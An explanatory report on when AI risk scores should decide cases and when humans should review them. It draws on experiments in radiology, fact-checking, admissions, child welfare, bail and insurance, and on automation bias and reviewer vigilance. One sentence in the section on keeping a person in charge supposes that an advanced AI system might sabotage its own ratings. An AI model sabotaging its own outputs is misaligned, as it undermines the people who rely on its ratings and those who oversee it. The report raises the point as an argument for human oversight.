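A weight on a logarithm acts as a power on the factor, so a weight of 0.26 turns a factor of 6 into 6^0.26, or about 1.6. Suppose a radiologist's own evidence gives a probability of 25%, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 6. The correct probability is again 67%, but with the average weights from the experiment, the radiologist would report about 38%.

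Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how radiologists used the AI's prediction. In the model that fit best, radiologists treated the prediction as independent of what they had already seen in the image. Giving the AI too little weight can't alone explain why seeing its prediction made some readings worse. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust their assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changed would change for the better.

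Ignoring the overlap can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a clear sign of it and puts the probability at 70%. The AI then gives a score of 30%. Taken alone, that score is evidence for the finding because it is above the 10% base rate. It multiplies the odds by almost 4, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 90%. But if the AI normally gives much higher scores to images with a sign this clear, a score of 30% is a reason for doubt, and the estimate should probably fall below 70%.

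In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that ignoring the overlap would push the estimate the wrong way in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' error by about 4 percentage points.

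They then worked out who should decide each case, assuming each human reading costs $10. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs far more, people should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. At scores near zero, the AI's prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone still did better than radiologists who saw its prediction. A go/refer design could therefore let the AI clear the lowest scores, provided the organisation accepted the expert panel as its standard.

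The experiment shows what happens soon after radiologists start using a new tool. They saw 50 examples of its output beforehand but did not get months of feedback on when it was wrong. Of the radiologists in the experiment, 48% did better with the AI than without it. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers, but that system also marked the suspicious areas, which may be easier to check than a probability alone. The experiment first appeared as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in a working-paper series without peer review.

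### Estimating a policy from people's accuracy

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a simpler way to decide which cases people should handle. They tried it on fact-checking, where participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned more for accurate answers. Participants could search the web. GPT-4o, a large language model used without internet access, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

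In the first round, 1,501 people in the United States judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's score. The researchers estimated how often people were right at each score and compared that with how often they would have been right by following the score. A person who answers "true" to every statement with a score of 81% will be right 81% of the time, and a person who answers "false" to every statement with a score of 24% will be right 76% of the time.

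| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the score | Accuracy of people who saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI on statements with mid-range scores and less accurate towards either end of the scale. Their accuracy was equal at scores of about 33% and 69%, so the best policy was to let the AI decide statements that scored below 33% or above 69% and give the rest to people. This report calls this a three-way design. A go/refer design in which "go" meant publishing a statement as true would also send people the statements that scored below 33%, where they were slightly less accurate than the AI.

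The estimated curve also showed that people should see the score on each statement they kept. The curve bends upwards at both ends, so people are right more often, on average, when they see each statement's own score than when they see only the average score for all the statements they kept.

The method can predict results for many possible systems from one round of data. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability on the screen, not on what the rest of the system does. A second round tested that assumption on about 2,000 new participants, who judged statements under several arrangements.

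| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without a score | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the score | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without the score | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with the score | 74.9% |

The predictions from the first round were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without a score. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people.

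Automating the confident cases and showing people the score on the rest gave the highest accuracy, but the last two rows differ by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the score's value came from using it to decide which statements people should judge. The AI handled the statements with informative scores, so those left for people had scores fairly near 50%, which gave reviewers little information.

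### Overconfidence in one's own evidence

The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason. They weighted the AI's score roughly as they should have, at 0.8 on the scale used for the radiologists, and gave their own evidence far too much weight, at 1.6. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people give the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves, though two experiments on different tasks can't establish that. A course that teaches staff to trust the model more would do little for people who mainly overrate themselves.

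Confident scores also made participants work less. They spent about 40% less time on statements with a score of 100% than on those with a score of 50%. This only slightly reduced the quality of their own evidence, mostly on statements that the AI rated as very likely false.

Part of people's advantage over GPT-4o in this experiment came from web search, which GPT-4o did not have. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access, using the human accuracy they had measured in 2024. The share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. Sol alone would judge 86.4% of statements correctly, and the best division of work between Sol and people would raise that to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's score and made every decision themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%.

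These figures are predictions, because nobody showed Sol's scores to new participants. People might learn to rely more on a better model. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The type of help may matter more than whether a reviewer gets any. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who rated whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI system searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the system 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

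The AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. Using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the human vote otherwise, raised accuracy to 89.3%. On the 280 sentences decided by the human vote, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The 89.3% is a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

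They then tried nine kinds of help with separate groups of raters. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. None of the other kinds of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quotations did much better when the AI was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Double counting may partly explain the difference, because a rater who reads a quotation and then sees a verdict based on it can easily treat the verdict as a second piece of evidence. The study did not test that explanation, and because it tested nine kinds of help, the modest success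 of the quotations alone could also be luck.

When raters with the quotations handled the difficult sentences in a later round, the divided system's overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice probably accounts for some of that rise, because earlier participants could join again and individual unaided raters improved over the same period, from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences by the last round. By then, the quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them significantly worse. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience.

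### Better than whom?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, as summarised by Jain and colleagues, found that human-AI combinations often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combinations were more likely to succeed when people were better than the AI at the task, or when the AI did only part of it.

The same data can support both the claim that AI assistance works and the claim that it fails. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the score raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, which a vendor could fairly call an improvement. But the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, so it did better than people who saw its score. A buyer needs to see both comparisons, although the second is relevant only if the organisation is willing to let the AI decide on its own.

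Jain and colleagues' results fit the meta-analysis. The AI did better than the raters across all the sentences, but the raters did better on a group selected by confidence, and one kind of help improved results somewhat on that group. Dividing the work first can therefore create conditions in which advice might help.

### Admissions officers and two rival scores

In the experiments described so far, researchers could mark answers as right or wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions that have no agreed correct answer. A selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The score was purely advisory.

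The researchers built two models from slightly different historical data. The models had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, with no indication that the other model disagreed. If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants whose higher score was shown would have had a better chance of admission.

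On average, a higher score made no meaningful difference to officers' decisions, even when the two models disagreed substantially. This is reassuring for applicants, because arbitrary differences between the models did not decide their outcomes. But it does not show that the scores were useful, since the result would have been the same if officers had ignored them, and the experiment had no group without scores for comparison.

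Officers may also have been right to give the score little weight. The models used academic records and other information from the application, which officers read in full. The score may add very little for someone who has already considered all of its inputs, as with the insurance reviewer who should have stayed at 40%. It could still have helped the university choose which files to read early, which was one of the reasons for having it, but Lee and colleagues did not test that use.

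### When advice is worth having

Advice from a model can improve decisions if the reviewer knows something relevant that the model does not, and can weigh it properly against the score. A reviewer who knows nothing extra will do best, on average, by following the score. If they do know something extra but weigh it badly, the resulting mistakes can cancel out the benefit of knowing it.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers know things that the score misses before it buys anything. It hides the score from reviewers on a sample of cases, records their risk estimates, and waits for the outcomes. It then compares cases with similar scores. If reviewers gave higher estimates to the cases that turned out badly than to those that turned out well, they had information that the score did not contain. The radiologists passed this test. Lee and colleagues cite a trial of student advising at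 Georgia State University in which advisers appeared to use information from outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of their interventions.

The radiologists' results with the AI show that passing is not enough. The organisation also has to compare decisions made with and without the score on similar cases, chosen at random. Reviewers are more likely to weigh the score well if they know which facts went into it. An insurance reviewer who knows that the model had the policy date but not the garage's account can set the date aside and concentrate on the phone call. It is easier to know what the score already covers when the new evidence comes from a separate source, such as a call, a visit or a laboratory test, than when the reviewer looks again at the same image.

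A formula can also do the weighing. The reviewer records an estimate before seeing the score, and a statistical model fitted to past cases combines the two. The model learns how much the reviewer's estimate adds at each score, so it can allow for the overlap between them that people ignore. This method ranked pairs of patients correctly 88% of the time in the radiology experiment. In the fact-checking experiment it reached 75.3%, hardly better than the 74.9% from automating the confident cases and leaving the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues warn in both papers that reviewers might exaggerate their estimates once they realise that a formula will give those estimates only part of the weight.

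### Keeping a person in charge for other reasons

Many organisations want a person to decide because someone should hear the applicant, explain a refusal and answer for it. This argument is about accountability, so evidence that people misuse scores does not refute it. Jain and colleagues give further reasons for human oversight of AI systems. Some judgements are about what people want, and people are right about those by definition. An advanced AI system might sabotage its own ratings, so its developers should not rely on it to check itself.

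An organisation with such reasons can still work out how much accuracy it loses by keeping people in control. In the fact-checking experiment, having people decide everything with the score led to 26 more mistakes per 1,000 statements than the best division of work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the predicted difference is 37. The loss can therefore grow as models improve, even if the people are as good as before.

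The value of showing people the score also depends on whether the AI is allowed to decide any cases itself. Showing the score prevented about 35 mistakes per 1,000 when a person had to judge every statement, but only about 2 when the AI could decide the cases it was confident about and people saw the score on the rest. An organisation that has ruled out automation may therefore have a good reason to show its staff the score, even though doing so would be almost useless in a system where the AI decides some cases.

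A person can be accountable for every refusal without deciding every case. An insurer that wants a named employee to answer for each rejected claim can use a go/refer design, in which each claim is either paid on the network's score or referred to an employee. The employees would have fewer files to read and more time to phone the garage.

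## How reviewers perform under volume, pressure and targets

Reading the 1,085 flagged files in the first worked example at five minutes each would take one person about 90 hours, or more than two weeks of full-time work. About ten in every eleven of those files are false alarms, so a reviewer who reads 20 in a row has roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing no bad cases.

A reviewer who cleared the whole pile without reading it would be right 91% of the time. The queue would be short, and no applicant would complain. At two minutes a file, the pile takes 36 hours instead of 90. The reviewer would have little way of knowing how many extra errors the faster pace had caused, because a wrongly cleared file looks like any other until the loan defaults or the tumour grows.

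### Rare cases and vigilance

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a visual target. They missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

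Referral can therefore help reviewers simply by making bad cases more common in the pile they read. In the worked example, bad cases are 1% of all files but 9% of the flagged pile. It is a big assumption that laboratory error rates for pictures would apply to loan applications. If they did, a person reading all 10,000 files would miss 30 of the 100 bad cases. A person reading only the flagged pile would miss about 15 of the 95 bad cases in it, and the machine would already have cleared the other 5, so about 20 would be missed in total.

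Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular screening work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found 7, and at least one found each of the other 8.

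Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. They argue that motivation can't explain the gap, because radiologists should have tried harder with what looked like real patients. That seems reasonable, but an earlier radiologist had already read some of the planted mammograms as normal, so the 30% doesn't estimate how many cancers radiologists normally miss.

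Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people on average stayed about as good at telling them from everything else, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. The shift in this threshold was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. The published studies may overestimate the average shift, since the smaller studies tended to find the biggest effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

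When cancer is rare, a faint shadow is usually harmless, so a reviewer trying to make as few mistakes as possible is sensible to want more evidence before recommending a follow-up. But this is a bad policy if a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless follow-up. The reviewer is in effect applying their own threshold, and an organisation that set the machine's threshold carefully may never learn what the reviewer's is.

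Frequent feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every search whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthened their expectation of finding nothing.

Reviewers may also miss rare targets because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks and shorter shifts should help, but if the main cause is that reviewers have raised their own threshold for flagging a case, they will still clear too many cases when well rested.

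### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

A referred file often arrives with the machine's recommendation attached. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow that recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) divides the mistakes that can result into omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. A reviewer in a go/refer design mainly risks commission errors, because the reviewer sees only files that the machine did not clear.

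*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how far wrong suggestions can sway trained people. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 ratings wrong.

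| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the inexperienced radiologists would have been correct about 62% of the time, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion. So they too often followed wrong suggestions and departed from right ones.

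The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done without any. The gap between the two therefore includes the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A more accurate product would mislead people less often, but they might trust each suggestion more.

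Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared radiologists' readings with and without marks from commercial software. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans for aneurysms both ways, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had a false mark on a healthy artery. The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at those places in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way.

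The same marks helped the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the study was so small that the drop in specificity could be due to chance. A hospital might well accept that trade-off. In Kim and colleagues' study, two radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

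In a third experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or badly wrong. Residents early in their training chose the right next step 77% of the time with a good estimate and 45% with a bad one. On the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 91% with good estimates and 89% with bad ones.

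Experience protected people almost completely in the two newer experiments and only partly in the first. The groups were tiny (five very experienced radiologists in one study, three in another), so the difference in results may be due to chance. The tasks also differed. Dratsch's radiologists picked an exact category on a scale, where a plausible suggestion can easily move someone by one step, while the aneurysm readers judged whether an aneurysm was present. An organisation that staffs its referral desk with new recruits should assume that a wrong score will mislead them.

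### Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Evidence from a real workplace, the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests the opposite. Since 2016, hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model rather than a neural network. A screener takes the caller's allegation, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which uses county data to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to investigate. Here, "go" means screening out the call, so the family is not investigated.

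A person decides every call, so the score is advisory. At the top of the scale, though, the default is to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor to approve the override. Disagreeing there takes more work than agreeing, so one might expect a good deal of automation bias.

For a time, the software calculated some of the model's inputs wrongly, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown. Screeners changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

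Screeners probably managed this because they had evidence of their own. They had heard the caller, and they could check the family's file for the history that the software had miscounted. The radiologists who were given wrong suggestions had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. The type of error also matters. A person with the file can spot a miscounted record, but a weakness in the model itself, such as reliance on a misleading pattern in its training data, may not be visible in any one file.

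*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* goes further and concludes that screeners with the tool did better than people alone or full automation would have. Its evidence is that a larger share of the families sent for investigation received services after the tool arrived. That is encouraging, but other things may have changed between the two periods, and the county never tried full automation. The agency also decides who gets services, so the measure partly depends on its staff's opinions.

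Overrides in Allegheny also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the tool would have decided by itself. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated was 20% under the tool alone and 9% under the screeners.

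### Judges who override risk scores

Judges in American bail hearings often see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they are free to ignore both. It is hard to measure whether they should, because the court can see whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases them. When a judge detains someone against the recommendation, nobody learns what would have happened if that person had been released.

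*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's. The comparison relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The paper found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

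Overrides can also follow a pattern nobody intended. Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

The Allegheny screeners' overrides narrowed a racial gap, while the Kentucky judges' overrides widened one. Some people in some jobs can spot the machine's mistakes, and others make things worse by overriding it. An average hides this difference, and so does an override rate, because a judge who overrides a fifth of recommendations may belong to either the 90% or the 10%. An organisation therefore has to compare outcomes for each reviewer. If it finds a few excellent reviewers, it may be tempted to send them every case.

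### How many files to send

Reviewers usually become less accurate as their queues grow, so each extra file can worsen decisions about the others. In the invented example below, files are referred in groups of 100, starting with those on which the machine is least reliable.

| Files referred | Machine's error rate on the last 100 added | Reviewer's error rate at this load | Total mistakes avoided by referring |
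|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 200 | 45% | 8% | 79 |
| 300 | 40% | 12% | 99 |
| 400 | 30% | 20% | 85 |
| 500 | 20% | 30% | 35 |

The best number of files to refer is 300. Referring the fourth group as well would prevent 10 mistakes in that group, because the reviewer would get 20% of those files wrong and the machine 30%. But the heavier load would also raise the reviewer's error rate on the first 300 files from 12% to 20%, adding 24 mistakes. The learning-to-defer rule, which compares the machine and the reviewer on one case at a time, would still refer the fourth group unless it included the effect of load on the reviewer.

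Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, developed a procedure for choosing how many cases, and which ones, to refer to a person whose accuracy depends on workload. For each possible number of referrals, the system calculates how much referring each case would reduce the expected cost at that workload. It ranks the cases by this reduction and adds up the reductions for that number of cases from the top of the list. It then picks the number of referrals with the largest total. They proved that this gives the lowest expected cost, provided the system knows how often the person catches bad cases and raises false alarms at each workload.

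To measure those rates, they had people classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. Participants followed a written decision tree that, used correctly, catches 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others. They had two minutes for 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and each took about 12 seconds to classify. Accuracy fell at the higher loads.

Much of that fall came from unfinished work. When time ran out, the software labelled the remaining objects at random, with about a 50% chance of each answer. Kaza and colleagues roughly reproduce the results with a very simple model in which a person classifies ten objects properly and coin tosses settle the rest. With 15 objects, the model predicts that about 75% of hostile objects will be caught and about 20% of the others wrongly flagged, even though the person's judgement never gets worse. The experiment is therefore better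 evidence of what happens when people run out of time than of whether they judge badly under strain. The researchers also excluded 10 of the 28 participants for finishing too few tasks, and these may have been the people the load affected most.

In a second experiment with 14 usable participants, the procedure led to clearly lower costs than a policy that always referred seven objects chosen at random. Both policies sent people similar numbers of objects, so most of the gain probably came from choosing the right ones. In computer simulations, a policy that chose cases well but always sent the same number did almost as well as one that varied the number with each batch. An office can therefore find a sensible daily load once and keep to it, which is also easier on the staff.

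A go/refer organisation has to refer whatever the machine does not clear, so it can't always keep reviewers' workload at the best level. Managers who don't want a longer queue or more wrong clearances may ask for faster decisions.

### nH Predict and the reported targets

Employers can measure how closely reviewers follow the machine, as well as how fast they work. The best-known allegation that an employer did this concerns nH Predict, a program that estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, used it for patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled Americans. The plaintiffs suing over the program call it an AI model, but it is unclear from public accounts whether it is a neural network. Here "go" means the insurer keeps paying for the stay, and "no-go"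 means it stops.

Ross and Herman made the targets public in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients’ rehab care* (2023), an article for the health news site STAT. Drawing on internal documents and former employees, they reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 3% of the program's estimate, later narrowed to 1%. Employees who strayed from the estimates said they risked discipline or dismissal.

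On a 20-day estimate, 1% is about five hours. Such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients, so a case manager who let one patient stay an extra week would have to offset it with shorter stays for others. Even a case manager who thought the estimate was wrong, and had the authority to say so, would have had a reason to keep quiet. This differs from automation bias because the employee may see the error.

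Also in November 2023, the estates of two former patients filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They likewise allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. Their complaint is one side's account, so it does not independently confirm STAT's reporting.

The complaint also alleges a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. It adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. They are likely to have unusually strong cases, so their reversal rate can't be applied to the denials that weren't appealed. The small number of appeals also doesn't show that those denials were right, since many patients were old, ill and unlikely to start a legal process.

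UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It said that staff use the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. The first claim could be true even with the reported targets, because a person may have made every decision while a performance goal determined most of the outcomes in advance.

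In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case depends partly on whether they did. The ruling allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from the company and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

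### Legitimacy and blame

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them, and that the policies also cause harm. A promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. When critics ask whether the tool is accurate enough, the agency can answer that a person always has the final say.

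*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots suddenly in control. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors, although automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

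The reviewer with 1,085 files is in a similar position. If a loan they cleared defaults, the record has their name on it but probably doesn't show that they had five minutes to review it and had just read ten false alarms.

Screeners in Allegheny did notice wrong scores, which is a fair objection to Green's more sweeping claims but not to his proposal. He wants agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, and then to submit that evidence to public review. Allegheny might have passed such a test, but an agency that planned to give new recruits a score and two minutes per file would have trouble passing.

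### What might help reviewers

More time helps people who can't finish their work, as in the radar experiment. It does much less for vigilance, since reviewers who expect to find nothing can take the extra time and still miss a target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. Researchers have made people wait before answering, shown them half of the picture at a time, and used eye trackers to point out the areas they had not looked at. None of these methods removed the low-prevalence effect. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

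Reviewers need the authority to disagree because without it review is a formality, and the law may not count the result as a human decision. The screeners in Allegheny used this authority well. Most of the bail judges had far more of it and used it badly, so authority needs to come with relevant evidence and some check on results. Reviewers must also be able to use it in practice, and a case manager with a 1% target has it only formally.

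Dratsch suggests that reviewers will be less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their decisions. But the prospect of a lawsuit made two of the radiologists in Kim's study more inclined to follow the software. Accountability pushes people towards whichever mistake is less likely to get them into trouble. If an employer investigates every override that goes wrong but never an agreement that does, accountable staff will agree with the machine.

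Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think first. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Kim's experiment instead told radiologists to look at the software's marks first, which may have made the marks more persuasive.

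Reviewers who record a first judgement before seeing the AI's output can still abandon it for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents who reread mammograms with AI output, some residents changed their rating because the AI output showed them something they had overlooked. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Recording the first judgement does let an organisation see these changes and check which ones were improvements. But reviewers must first read every file in full without the machine's help, so the organisation can't count on the score to save time.

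Planted test cases have the best experimental support as a way to keep reviewers vigilant. Airports already use software that projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, tells the screener immediately after a detection that it was a test, and records each screener's performance. Becker and colleagues tried something similar with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In one experiment, a T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary searches, and the researchers mixed in 50 test searches that always contained one. With the test searches added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

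The tests worked only for targets like the planted ones. When people had to look for both a T and an O, and every test contained a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested this was because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. A lender that plants last year's frauds in the queue may therefore improve its reviewers' detection of similar frauds but not of new kinds. People probably improved because targets seemed less rare, rather than because they got feedback.

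Planting test cases is feasible outside airports. None of the 14 radiologists in the hospital experiment reported noticing that a planted mammogram was not part of their normal work, and Evans and colleagues suggest using the method for routine audits. Inventing a convincing patient takes effort, and the extra files take time to read. In the worked example, planting one test case for every ten flagged files would add about nine hours of reading.

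Tests with planted cases measure a team better than they measure one person. A reviewer who normally misses 30% of bad cases could easily miss from 2 to 10 of 20 planted ones, so differences between reviewers who each had 20 tests would mostly be due to luck.

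## How errors are found once the system is running

Planted test cases measure how well reviewers handle the files they open, but they can't find bad cases that the machine cleared, such as the 5 among the 8,915 it cleared in the first worked example.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

How long a wrong clearance stays hidden depends on the job. A bad loan is discovered when the borrower stops paying, perhaps years after approval. A missed tumour may be diagnosed between screenings, as an interval cancer. A false benefit claim may never be discovered, because the claimant has no reason to report it and nobody else is looking for it.

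Wrong refusals are harder to find in lending, because someone who never got a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which an organisation's earlier decisions determine which outcomes it can see. Liu and colleagues point out that a bank that tests a model on past loans therefore measures the model's error only among people it approved. They cite research in which such tests misrepresented accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

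The gap in the records can be large. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses loan applications to CommBank, an Australian bank. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. If the bank had funded every application, the default rate over the same period could have been anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the additional loans defaulted, to 56%, if all of them did. The true rate is surely much nearer 0.9%, but it can't be determined from the records alone.

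When the person who decided knew something that isn't in the data, approved applicants are a poor guide to how refused applicants with similar files would have behaved. Suppose 100 applicants have the same poor credit record. A loan officer talks to all of them and approves the 20 who have a good explanation, and 2 of those 20 default. Of the 80 she refused, 32 would have defaulted.

The lender's data now contain 20 loans to people with this credit record, of which 10% defaulted, but the true default rate for the whole group is 34%. A model trained on these loans will give everyone in the group a score of about 10%. If the lender lets the model approve anyone who scores below 12%, all 100 people get loans and 34 default. A test on past loans would not have exposed the problem, because those loans went to the same hand-picked people.

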